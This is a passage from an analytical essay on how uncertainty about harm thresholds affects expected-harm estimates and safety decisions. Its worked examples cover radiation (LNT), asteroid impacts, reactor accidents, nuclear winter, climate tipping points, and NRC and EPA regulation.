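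Forty times the LNT harm is still a generous limit, since a 1% weight on it would add 39% to the estimate. Direct studies can lower the limit further, because large harms are much easier to detect. In the earlier example, detecting the LNT harm at 10 mGy takes over 600,000 people, but detecting five times that harm takes only about 26,000. Wakeford argues that if LNT seriously underestimated the risk, the existing low-dose studies should show it, and they show no consistent pattern of that kind. These studies are much worse at distinguishing LNT from no harm, so they are much weaker evidence against a threshold than against a very steep curve.

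There may be no such data for disasters that have never happened. Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out completely, but there is no plausible mechanism for it, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two expected losses cancel. A plausible mechanism would give a reason to think that the action is more dangerous than the alternative.

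Demanding a detailed mechanism would be too strict, since many of the errors that Ord and colleagues worry about involve mechanisms nobody had thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo could not have described how lithium-7 would double the yield, but they knew they were detonating a new kind of device full of material that might react. That was reason enough to allow for a larger explosion than their model predicted.

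## Catastrophes whose harm begins at an uncertain threshold

Small asteroids hit the Earth often and large ones very rarely. A threshold that makes most small impacts harmless may not change the harm from large ones, so applying a single discount to the whole hazard would be wrong. The calculation has to add up the expected harm from impacts of every size.

### Adding up events of different sizes

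Write f(D) for the number of events of size D expected in a year, h(D) for the harm each would do without a threshold, and p(D) for the probability that an event of that size lies below one. In the cut-off model,

expected harm per year = the sum over all sizes of f(D) × h(D) × (1 − p(D)).

Take an invented industry that sometimes releases a poisonous gas. Nobody is sure whether small releases are harmless.

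| Release | Events per year | Deaths per event without a threshold | Deaths per year without a threshold | Threshold probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 0.2 | 32 |
| Large | 0.001 | 60,000 | 60 | 0.01 | 59.4 |
| All | | | 150 | | 111.4 |

The possible threshold reduces expected deaths from small releases by 60%, but those from large releases by only 1%, and the total falls by about a quarter. An assessor who studied only small releases and applied the 60% reduction to all releases would estimate 60 deaths a year, little more than half the correct figure. If all the releases share one threshold, small releases cause either no deaths or about 50 a year, and the expected 20 is a probability-weighted average of the two.

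The more sharply the frequency of events falls with size, the more total expected harm depends on whether the smallest events are harmful. Suppose harm is proportional to size and sizes come in four classes, each ten times as large as the one below. If each class is also ten times as rare as the one below, all four contribute equally. If each is only five times as rare, the contribution doubles from one class to the next, and the smallest class supplies 7% of the expected harm. If each is 20 times as rare, the contribution halves each time, and the smallest class supplies 53%.

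### Asteroids

In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a report for NASA, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) simulated nearly 60 million impacts by asteroids between 20 metres and 10 kilometres across. They gave each asteroid a random density, speed, angle and point of impact. They then calculated the casualties from blast and heat, from tsunamis, and from the worldwide climate disruption caused when a large impact throws debris into the atmosphere. For each impact, they counted only the hazard that caused the most casualties.

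In their model, global effects begin at an energy equivalent to 40 billion tonnes of TNT (40 gigatons). Above that, the share of the world's population that becomes casualties is uncertain. At 300 gigatons it is between zero and 30%, with 10% most likely. At 1,000 gigatons it is between 10% and 50%.

Astronomers look for asteroids by size, but an asteroid's energy also depends on its density and speed, so the fixed threshold in energy becomes an uncertain threshold in diameter. In the simulations, the smallest asteroid that could cause global effects was 280 metres across. Half of the asteroids 1 kilometre across caused global effects, as did all of those over 1.6 kilometres. Stokes and colleagues write that asteroids of up to 3 kilometres may have no global effects, which seems to contradict the 1.6-kilometre figure. The likely explanation is that the lowest possible casualty share is still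 zero at 600 gigatons, and a slow, low-density asteroid 3 kilometres across can have less energy than that.

Using average values for density and speed would hide much of the danger from smaller asteroids. If half of the 1-kilometre asteroids exceed 40 gigatons, a typical 500-metre one, with an eighth of the volume, would release only about 5 gigatons and cause no global casualties. But a few 500-metre asteroids are exceptionally dense and fast, and these raise the average to about 870,000 global casualties per impact, nearly three times the average from blast and heat. Stokes and colleagues found that global effects become important at smaller sizes than in a 2003 study for NASA, and they attribute the difference to that study's use of average values.

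The team then multiplied the average casualties for each size by the expected number of impacts. The first two columns of figures below show their results in three bands. The other two show how the global casualties would change if there were a 50% chance that no asteroid below a certain size has global effects.

| Asteroid diameter | Casualties per year from blast and heat | Global casualties per year | Global, with a 50% chance of none below 1 km | Global, with a 50% chance of none below 2 km |
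|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 24 | 185 | 92 | 92 |
| 1–2 km | 17 | 1,740 | 1,740 | 870 |
| Over 2 km | 7 | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| All (rounded separately) | 47 | 2,435 | 2,343 | 1,473 |

Doubt about whether asteroids under 1 kilometre have global effects lowers total expected casualties by only 4%. The same degree of doubt about asteroids up to 2 kilometres lowers them by 40%, because asteroids of 1 to 2 kilometres account for over 70% of the expected global casualties. So even when the events are large, a threshold matters a great deal if it might lie among the sizes that cause most of the expected harm. Nobody has observed an impact on the Earth that would settle where global effects begin.

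The atmosphere creates a second threshold, which scientists understand much better. Most stony asteroids less than about 50 metres across release their energy too high up to hurt anyone on the ground. About 5% of asteroids are rich in metal and can get through the atmosphere at smaller sizes, so the threshold varies from one asteroid to another. Asteroids between 20 and 63 metres across hit the Earth far more often than larger ones but cause only one expected casualty a year in total.

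Surveys change which threshold matters. They find the largest asteroids most easily, and an asteroid whose orbit is known to miss the Earth adds nothing to the risk. Suppose a survey had cleared 97% of asteroids over 1 kilometre and 60% of smaller ones. About 142 expected global casualties a year would remain, and asteroids under 1 kilometre would account for 52% of them, up from 8% before the survey. Doubt about whether those smaller asteroids have global effects would matter much more. Stokes and colleagues expected real surveys to have a similar effect on the total, leaving undiscovered asteroids to account for about 180 casualties a year by 2023, with global effects still making up about 95% of the risk.

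These annual averages do not resemble any actual year, because asteroids over 1 kilometre across hit the Earth only about once in half a million years, and in nearly every year no asteroid kills anyone. A 95% upper limit on casualties in a single year would be zero. Reinhardt, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Asteroid Risk Assessment*, argue that average casualties are of limited practical use for events this rare and destructive. The probability of exceeding each number of casualties is more informative. By that measure, the surveys achieved more than the average suggests. Stokes and colleagues projected that discoveries up to 2023 would cut average casualties by a factor of about ten, but would cut the toll that has a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded each year by a factor of more than 100. The chance of an impact with at least 10,000 casualties hardly changed, since much smaller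 asteroids can cause one.

### Reactor accidents

Boslough (2019) notes that engineers first developed this kind of risk assessment for failures of structures such as bridges and dams. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used it for reactors, where the threshold can matter far more than for asteroids. A severe accident might expose a few people to large doses of radiation and a very large number to small doses. Most of the cancers that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts may then come from doses that some experts consider harmless.

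The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, published in 2012, estimates the health effects of severe accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The analysts wanted a more realistic estimate than those of earlier studies, which had made pessimistic assumptions. They simulated how the reactor core would be damaged, how much radioactive material would escape, where the weather would carry it and how people would evacuate. They then converted the resulting doses into a risk of fatal cancer.

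For that last step they used four harm models, as NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 5* explains, to reflect the range of expert opinion. One was LNT. The others left out doses below a chosen level:

- 10 millirem a year (0.1 mSv)
- 620 millirem a year (6.2 mSv), the average American's dose from natural background and medical scans
- 5 rem in a year (50 mSv) or 10 rem in a lifetime (100 mSv).

These are cut-off thresholds, because a dose above the level counts in full. The following invented accident shows how much the choice can matter. It uses the illustrative risk of 0.1 cancers per gray, and people receive all the doses within a year.

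| People exposed | Dose to each | LNT | 0.1 mSv cut-off | 6.2 mSv cut-off | 50 mSv cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 mSv | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 3 mSv | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 million | 0.05 mSv | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cancers | | 46 | 36 | 6 | 6 |

LNT predicts nearly eight times as many cancers as the models with the two highest cut-offs, although all four models give the same figure for the thousand people with the largest doses. If an assessor gave each model a 25% probability, the expected number of cancers would be 23.5, about half the LNT figure. The probability that the threshold lies above a group's dose would be 0.75 for the 2 million people, 0.5 for the 100,000 and zero for the 1,000. The 95% upper limit would still be the LNT figure of 46, because LNT's 25% probability is greater than the 5% that the limit leaves out.

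An annual cut-off can also exclude doses that a lifetime cut-off would count. Someone who moves back to a contaminated town might receive 6 mSv a year for 20 years, or 120 mSv in all. The 6.2 mSv rule would exclude every year's dose. The rule with the much higher annual limit would include them all, if exceeding 100 mSv in a lifetime is enough to make a dose count. Which rule makes sense depends on whether the body repairs one year's damage before the next, so choosing a time period means making a biological assumption.

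If a biological threshold of 6.2 mSv a year applied to the total dose, including background, the average American would have reached it before the accident.

The analysts calculated deaths from radiation sickness separately. Those deaths require a large dose, and nobody seriously disputes that they have a threshold. The uncertainty about small doses therefore affects the estimate of later cancers but not the estimate of early deaths.

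### Nuclear winter

In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that climatic catastrophe might have a rough threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Thompson and Schneider replied in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) that newer models predicted much milder cooling and gave no basis for a sharp threshold.

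Sagan's threshold was a number of warheads, but crops respond to lost sunlight and warmth, and several uncertain steps link the warheads to those losses. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces those steps for four scenarios, ranging from a single detonation to large exchanges. The committee considers how much there is to burn, how the fires behave, how high the smoke rises and what happens to it afterwards, before turning to the effects on climate and society. According to the National Academies' summary, the committee found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage and recommended that research groups compare their models systematically.

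These uncertainties multiply. Suppose the real threshold is a certain mass of soot in the stratosphere, and the best estimate is that 1,000 warheads would produce it. If the amount of fuel, the share that burns, the soot from each tonne burned and the share that reaches the stratosphere could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is roughly a factor of four. The threshold could then plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 4,000 warheads. Sagan's range is only as wide as a factor-of-two uncertainty in a single step would make it.

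Estimates of famine at different soot masses show no sign of a threshold in the range researchers have modelled. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models for six war scenarios. They assumed that international food trade would stop, and estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | People without food (millions) | Millions per million tonnes of soot |
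|---|---|---|
| 5 | 255 | 51 |
| 16 | 926 | 58 |
| 27 | 1,426 | 53 |
| 37 | 2,081 | 56 |
| 47 | 2,512 | 53 |
| 150 | 5,341 | 36 |

Up to 47 million tonnes of soot, the number of people without food rises roughly in proportion to the soot. The curve flattens by 150 million tonnes because most of the world's people are already without food. But the rough proportionality depends partly on how people respond. If governments released food stocks, kept trading or gave people the grain that now feeds livestock, a small loss of harvest might cause little starvation. That would produce something like the shifted threshold model, in which the first few million tonnes of soot do no harm and every larger war does somewhat less harm than it would if harm were proportional to soot.

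Suppose the large war's 150 million tonnes is far above such a threshold, and the small war's 5 million tonnes has a 50% chance of being below it. The expected number of people without food after the small war then falls from 255 million to about 128 million. The effect on the total risk depends on how likely each war is. Even without a threshold, the small war would have to be 21 times as likely as the large one to contribute as much to the total. If the small war were twice as likely as the large one, the possible threshold would lower the combined total by only about 4%.

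Doubt about the smoke affects the estimated harm of wars of every size. Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have a lasting effect on the climate. If cities produce less soot than Xia and colleagues assumed, or if less of it rises, even the largest wars would do less harm. An assessor who represented this doubt as a threshold would correctly lower the estimated harm of small wars but overestimate the harm of large ones.

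*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) acknowledges that scientists remain divided over the likely effects. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes". Expected deaths are summed over wars of every size, so the calculation needs both. Estimates for intermediate wars would help to locate any threshold, but the extreme cases may still account for most of the expected deaths.

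### Climate tipping points

Warming doesn't arrive as separate events of different sizes. The dose rises gradually, and at some temperature a part of the climate system may begin a change that continues even if the warming stops. The loss is then much the same whether the temperature is just above the threshold or well above it. If the loss is L, the expected loss from warming of D degrees is

L × (1 − p(D)).

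With several tipping points, an assessor adds up one such term for each.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence and gave a range and a best estimate for each threshold. The right-hand columns treat every temperature in its range as equally likely to be the threshold, which is cruder than their judgement.

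| Part of the climate system | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Chance of crossing by 1.5°C | By 2°C | By 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 32% | 55% | 100% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 2% | 9% | 24% |

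The expected number of thresholds crossed rises from about 1.1 at 1.5°C to 2.1 at 2°C and 3.5 at 3°C. As with radiation, uncertainty about the thresholds smooths out the jumps, and no temperature is obviously safe. The sum assumes that the thresholds don't affect one another, but meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic circulation and lower the warming needed to tip it.

The ranges can change as new evidence arrives. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts the threshold for coral reefs at 1.2°C, with a range of 1.0–1.5°C. If every temperature in a range is equally likely, then at today's warming of about 1.4°C, the chance that the reefs have already passed their threshold is 40% using the older range and 80% using the newer one.

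Economists have used thresholds like these to study how fast to cut emissions. Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, found that even a modest loss from a collapse of the Atlantic circulation could justify large cuts, but that uncertainty about the threshold could make the best near-term cut smaller. A policymaker who knows the threshold can stop just short of it and avoid the loss entirely, but if the threshold is unknown, the same cut may be too small or unnecessary. In Lemoine and Traeger's model (2014, *Watch Your Step*), the policymaker also learns as the temperature rises, because each new temperature reached without tipping the climate rules out some of the possible thresholds.

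### Learning from past safe exposure

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a dose of 40 has turned out to be safe. The threshold must then lie between 40 and 100, with every value in that range still equally likely. The chance of crossing it by raising the dose from 40 to 50 is 10/60, or about 17%. Before anyone tried a dose, the chance that the threshold lay between 40 and 50 was only 10%.

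The same safe experience that seems to make the next step more dangerous has made a dose of 50 much safer. Its chance of causing harm has fallen from 50% to 17%, because the first 40 units are now known to be safe. The remaining danger lies in the untested range above 40, so the chance of harm from a dose of 90 falls only from 90% to 83%. An assessor can therefore learn a lot about slightly larger events from a record of safe small ones, but very little about the largest.

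The general formula uses F(D), the probability that the threshold is at or below D before any experience:

chance of crossing in the next d units = (F(D + d) − F(D))/(1 − F(D)).

F determines whether the next step becomes more or less dangerous. The table compares three starting beliefs. In the second, there is a 50% chance that no dose is harmful. In the third, the threshold lies between 1 and 1,000, and each doubling of the dose is equally likely to contain it.

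| Highest dose known to be safe | Threshold between 0 and 100 | Same, with a 50% chance of no harm at any dose | Threshold between 1 and 1,000, by doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 40 | 17% | 6% | 7% |
| 80 | 50% | 8% | 5% |

Each figure is the chance of crossing the threshold in the next 10 units. In the first column, the danger grows because the threshold must be below 100 and each safe dose leaves a smaller range where it could be. An assessor who is unsure of that upper limit should hesitate to conclude that the danger grows. In the second column, safe experience also makes it more likely that the dose will never do harm. After a safe dose of 40, that probability rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the next step is only slightly riskier than the first. In the third column, the danger of the next step falls because ten more units is a smaller proportional increase each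 time.

All of this assumes that people would notice at once if they crossed the threshold. If the harm takes time to appear, a dose that seems safe may already have been too high. Let v be the probability that harm would be visible by now if a dose of 40 had crossed the threshold. The chance that it has been crossed unnoticed is

0.4(1 − v)/(0.4(1 − v) + 0.6).

If v is 1, the chance that 40 was harmful is zero, as before. If v is 0.25, the chance is a third, and there is a further 11% chance of crossing the threshold in the next 10 units. If v is zero, the apparent safety of 40 is no evidence, and the chance remains 40%.

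Greenland's ice may take thousands of years to melt once it passes its threshold, so an ice sheet in irreversible decline might look much the same today as one that isn't. If so, the threshold range of 0.8–3.0°C implies a 27% chance that the ice sheet has already crossed, at 1.4°C of warming, and a 41% chance that it will have crossed by 1.7°C. An assessor who treats 1.4°C as proven safe would instead put the chance of crossing in the next 0.3°C at 19%. Cancer from radiation raises the same difficulty on a shorter timescale, since a population that is healthy five years after exposure may still develop extra tumours decades later.

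A threshold can also go unnoticed by chance. If a dose above the threshold causes a disaster only one time in ten, ten such doses in a row have a 35% chance of causing none. So v is 0.65, and after ten safe exposures there is still a 19% chance that 40 is too high. Disasters that would kill everyone pose a further problem because nobody would be left to record them, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about particle colliders.

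The threshold may also move. Clearing forest dries out the Amazon and could lower the amount of warming at which the rest of it dies back, so a temperature that the forest once survived might later destroy it. In the numerical example, a safe dose of 40 means the threshold is somewhere between 40 and 100. If the system then weakens and the threshold falls by 15, the range becomes 25 to 85, and a second dose of 40 has a one-in-four chance of doing harm.

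## When the adjustment changes a decision

Halving an estimate of harm does not always change what should be done about it. A safeguard whose expected benefit was ten times its cost is still worth adopting when the benefit falls to five times the cost, but a safeguard whose benefit barely exceeded its cost is not worth adopting after the same adjustment.

### The break-even rule

Let B be the value of the harm that a safeguard would prevent under the no-threshold model, C its cost, and R the ratio B/C. If the safeguard removes a dose entirely, and that dose lies below a threshold with probability p, the expected benefit is (1 − p)B. This exceeds the cost as long as

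p < 1 − 1/R.

Suppose a million American men would each receive 1 mGy, and shielding would prevent the exposure. The no-threshold estimate is 77 cancers. If society values preventing a cancer at $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, B is $385 million. Shielding that costs $38.5 million has an R of 10 and remains worthwhile until p reaches 0.9, but if it costs $257 million, R is 1.5 and the shielding stops being worthwhile once p reaches about a third.

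Most organisations buy the cheapest protection first. Their first measures may have an R of 50 and their last an R barely above 1, so a possible threshold usually affects how much protection they should buy rather than whether they should buy any.

If the assessor also gives weight to models that predict more harm than LNT, the average multiple of the LNT harm replaces 1 − p. With 30% weight on no harm, 50% on LNT and 20% on twice the LNT harm, the average is 0.9, and any safeguard with an R above 1.11 is worthwhile. If the 20% were on LNT instead, R would have to be above 1.43.

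The rule needs more care when a safeguard only reduces a dose. Suppose a safeguard lowers the dose to each of a million people from 15 to 10 mGy, and the cut-off threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 25 mGy. Expected cancers fall from 750 to 250. The safeguard prevents 500, as many as under LNT, because it may bring the whole dose below the threshold. Halving the LNT benefit because 15 mGy has a 50% chance of being harmless would therefore understate it. In the shifted model, the safeguard prevents only 188 cancers. The assessor should calculate the expected harm with and without the safeguard and compare the difference with the cost.

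### Rules tied to the upper limit

Some decision-makers act on the upper limit, requiring a safeguard if the risk could plausibly exceed some level, even if it probably doesn't. Suppose two regulators are considering the risk to American men. One requires the safeguard while the mean is above half its no-threshold value, and the other requires it while the upper limit is above half its no-threshold value. The first drops the requirement when p reaches 0.5, and the second when p reaches 0.86. The table repeats the comparison for fractions other than half.

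| Regulator acts while the figure is above | Mean-based rule stops at p = | Limit-based rule stops at p = |
|---|---|---|
| two-thirds of its no-threshold value | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| a half | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| a tenth | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| a hundredth | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, the limit-based rule reacts later because the upper limit falls slowly at first. In the last row, it reacts earlier because the limit reaches zero at p = 0.95 and the mean doesn't. The limit-based rule is therefore more cautious for ordinary safeguards but less cautious when R is above about 20. Cheap protection against a catastrophe often has an R that high, and someone who relies on a 95% limit in those cases will abandon the protection too soon.

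### When the ranking changes

When two safeguards compete for the same budget, a possible threshold can change which is better only if p differs between them. If p is the same, both benefits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose one programme removes tiny doses from millions of people and would prevent 100 cancers under LNT. Another removes larger doses from a few thousand people and would prevent 60. If p, the probability that a dose is below the threshold, is 0.7 for the tiny doses and 0.05 for the larger ones, the programmes would prevent an expected 30 and 57 cancers, so the second is better. The two would be equal if p for the tiny doses were 0.43. Because p can't be higher for a larger dose, allowing for a shared threshold always moves priority towards people with larger doses, at least when the programmes remove the doses entirely. Models that are steeper at low doses move priority towards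 people with smaller doses.

### When nobody trusts the probability

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think either colour more likely in the second. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Someone who has it won't treat two experts who put p at 0.1 and 0.9 as equivalent to two who both say 0.5.

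One way to model ambiguity aversion is to judge each option by the expert whose estimate is worst for it. Suppose a filter costs $40 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if there is no threshold. One expert puts the expected harm without the filter at $10 million, and the other puts it at $90 million. The average is $50 million, so the filter is worth buying at $40 million but would not be at $60 million. An ambiguity-averse buyer uses the $90 million estimate and would buy the filter at either price. The break-even rule still applies, but with the lowest credible value of p instead of the average.

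Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour the safeguard. Suppose a different filter costs $10 million, but one expert in four thinks it will release a chemical that does $120 million of harm, and the others think it is harmless. Its average total cost is $40 million, so someone who averages the experts' estimates will buy it. An ambiguity-averse buyer will refuse it, because the worst case is $130 million with the filter and $90 million without it.

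The weakness of this approach is that its result depends on who counts as a credible expert. If even one credible expert puts p at zero, the possible threshold has no effect on the decision, however many others think a threshold is almost certain. It also has no effect when a regulator simply assumes LNT.

### Whether to wait for a better study

A decision-maker may be able to learn more before paying for a safeguard. If p is 0.5 and the $100 million of harm would accumulate evenly over 20 years, buying the $40 million filter now has an expected net benefit of $10 million.

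A perfect study would show whether the threshold exists but would take two years. If there is no threshold, buying the filter after the study prevents the remaining $90 million of harm, for a net benefit of $50 million. If there is one, nobody buys the filter. The average of $50 million and zero is $25 million, which is $15 million more than the expected net benefit without the study, so the study is worth up to that much. Real studies can mislead, so the table includes two with a 5% false-positive rate. It also repeats the calculation for a filter that costs only $10 million. It leaves out the cost of the studies and any discounting.

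| Expected net benefit ($ million) | Filter costs 40 | Filter costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 10 | 40 |
| Wait for a perfect study | 25 | 40 |
| Wait for a study with 80% power | 19 | 35 |
| Wait for a study with 20% power | 5 | 35 |

Waiting for the study with 20% power adds $5 million of expected harm without changing the decision. A null result raises p only from 0.5 to 0.54, and after two years the expensive filter is still worth buying if p is below 0.56. The decision-maker would therefore buy it whatever the study found.

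For the cheap filter, even the perfect study has no value. There is a 50% chance that the filter is unnecessary, in which case the study could save its $10 million cost, but the expected loss from waiting equals the expected saving. Information is worth most when p is near the break-even point, because a modest change in p can then reverse the decision. If the buyer could resell the filter later, buying now and studying afterwards would be better still.

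### The ICRP's advice and its critics

In the summary of their 2004 draft, Land and colleagues see "no particular reason" to include a possible threshold in risk calculations for radiation protection. They think a threshold is not unlikely for cancers of certain tissues and can't be ruled out for all cancers as a group, but they think the evidence as a whole doesn't favour a universal threshold.

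Land and colleagues find that a possible threshold acts much like a larger DDREF. This is a poor reason to leave the threshold out, since they include an uncertain DDREF. By the break-even rule, the average threshold probabilities in their example would overturn the case for safeguards with an R below 1.5 at 10 mGy, 2 at 1 mGy and 3 at 0.1 mGy. Their advice is therefore sound for protection worth many times its cost, but doubtful for the last and most expensive reductions in very small doses.

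The ICRP also appeals to prudence, which Wojcik and Zölzer list among its four core values. They connect it to the precautionary principle, one version of which calls for precautions against a threat even before science has fully established cause and effect. But they say the principle does not require people to stop an activity at the slightest suspicion of risk. As early as 1959, the ICRP described dose limits as a compromise between harm and social benefits. Prudence in this sense can justify a low value of p, but decision-makers still have to compare the benefit with the cost.

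Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, argue that assuming LNT may not protect health at all. They accuse regulators of ignoring two side effects. Reducing a target risk can increase another, for instance when a company replaces a regulated chemical with a more dangerous one. People also ultimately pay for regulation, and may then have less to spend on their own safety. Overestimating the target risk makes regulators more likely to accept both side effects.

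These side effects belong in the break-even rule. If a safeguard prevents 77 cancers under LNT but causes 20 equally serious harms elsewhere, it does more expected harm than good once p is above 0.74, even if it costs nothing. The side effects occur whether or not LNT is true, so they are a reason to count all of a safeguard's consequences, but they aren't evidence for a threshold. Estimates of how much illness a dollar of regulation causes are also uncertain, so an assessor who discounts the cancers for uncertainty should discount the side effects too.

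Shamoun and colleagues also think that small doses may be beneficial. Moving probability from LNT to a model in which the dose prevents as much harm as LNT predicts it causes lowers the expected benefit of a safeguard twice as fast as moving it to a threshold model, in which the dose does no harm. An assessor who gave LNT and the beneficial model equal weight would expect no benefit from the safeguard, and so would pay nothing for it.

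### American radiation rules

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitioners wanted to raise the annual dose limit for workers from 50 to 100 mSv, and the limit for the public from 1 mSv to the same level. They also wanted to abolish the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which makes companies reduce doses below the limits where practical.

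The NRC refused to abandon LNT in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). It found no convincing evidence of a threshold, and pointed out that the National Academy of Sciences, the NCRP, the ICRP and the International Atomic Energy Agency supported LNT for radiation protection. It added that it uses LNT only as a basis for regulation, not to estimate the actual risk of low doses.

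American law requires the NRC to provide "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The break-even rule therefore could not have decided the request for a higher public limit. Even if the rule had applied, the request would have failed because p was too low. For a dose of 100 mSv to have no more expected harm than 1 mSv has under LNT, the probability of a threshold above 100 mSv would have to be at least 0.99. The atomic-bomb data are strong evidence against a threshold that high.

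The petitioners also called the cost of LNT-based rules enormous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that ALARA was worth its cost and that the petitioners had given it no reason to revisit its 1991 conclusion. Cost is relevant to ALARA because the requirement depends on what is practical.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *FINAL CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) quotes the order's claim that it is irrational to make nuclear plants protect people from doses smaller than those from nature. But the size of natural doses doesn't determine whether a further reduction is worthwhile. Under LNT, an extra millisievert does the same harm whether a person's natural dose is 1 mSv or 10.

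The NRC published its response in July 2026 as a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It kept the linear model because it knew of no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a fixed dose below which it would treat the cancer risk as zero, partly because a 2020 analysis concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, far below the 50 mSv a worker may receive in a year. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) adds that keeping the model should make the rule easier to defend in court, because the NRC had defended the model only five years earlier and little new evidence had appeared since.

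The NRC proposes to abolish ALARA and instead require companies to take specified measures as doses approach the limits. It argues that ALARA has turned into pressure to reduce doses whatever the cost. It also reports that companies' benchmarks for spending on dose reduction are generally well above the value the NRC places on avoiding the dose. This matters more than anything about thresholds because, if this is right, some of that spending has an R below 1 and isn't worthwhile even if LNT is exactly right.

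Another of its arguments is weak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that at low doses the margin of error includes zero harm. For American men, the margin includes zero as soon as the probability of a threshold exceeds 5%, and at that point the expected harm is still 95% of the LNT figure.

The NRC expects the whole package of changes to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year, but its cost-benefit summary gives no figure for extra cancers. At 0.1 cancers per gray and $5 million per cancer, extra cancers would cancel out the savings under LNT if 100,000 people each received about 0.2 mSv more a year, or 0.4 mSv with p at 0.5. So the result depends at least as much on whether doses rise as on whether a threshold exists. Whether doses will rise is disputed. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says he expects no major changes at existing large reactors (McDermott 2026, *As Trump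 boosts nuclear power*). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that companies would lose their incentive to keep protecting people as well as they do now (Texas Public Radio 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

Public comments on the radiation rule closed on 31 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the order gave the NRC 18 months to finish its new rules, which puts the deadline in late November 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a final rule on licensing hearings that the NRC issued under the same order on 3 November, but the radiation rule still appeared to be pending. LNT has so far been kept because evidence for a threshold is lacking, while the NRC's main stated reason for dropping ALARA is the cost of control.

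### Chloroform in drinking water

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but also reacts with traces of plant matter to form chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents at high doses. Shamoun and colleagues write that the EPA began using LNT for chloroform in 1979, on the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The EPA had earlier favoured a linear model for carcinogens because it was more likely to overestimate a risk than underestimate it.

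American law requires the EPA to set a health goal for each regulated contaminant in drinking water. The goal is the level at which the agency knows of and expects no harm, with a margin of safety. Water companies have to meet only a separate limit, which the EPA sets as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For a carcinogen without a threshold, the goal is normally zero.

By 1998 EPA scientists had concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer by killing cells, which the body then replaces by rapid cell division. A dose too small to kill cells should therefore be harmless. The agency considered a goal of 300 parts per billion but chose zero, saying it wanted more discussion with its scientific advisers before departing from LNT. Chemical manufacturers sued. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court struck down the zero goal because the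 law required the EPA to use the best available science, and the agency had accepted that this science supported a threshold. The EPA later set the goal at 70 parts per billion.

Averaging over the models would not have produced that result. Unless p is exactly 1, every dose above zero has some expected harm, so an assessor who wanted no expected harm would still choose zero. The court instead held the EPA to the model that the evidence best supported. Under that standard, p changes the decision once a threshold is clearly more likely than not, whereas the NRC demanded convincing evidence before it would give up LNT. The scientific case for a threshold was also much stronger for chloroform than for radiation, but it was the law that required the EPA to act on it.

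Cost played almost no part, because the goal is not legally binding. The enforceable limit of 80 parts per billion, which covers chloroform and three related chemicals combined, stayed in place. A zero goal could still have mattered later by pressuring the EPA to tighten that limit. If water companies had responded by using less chlorine, any reduction in cancer would have had to be weighed against more infections.

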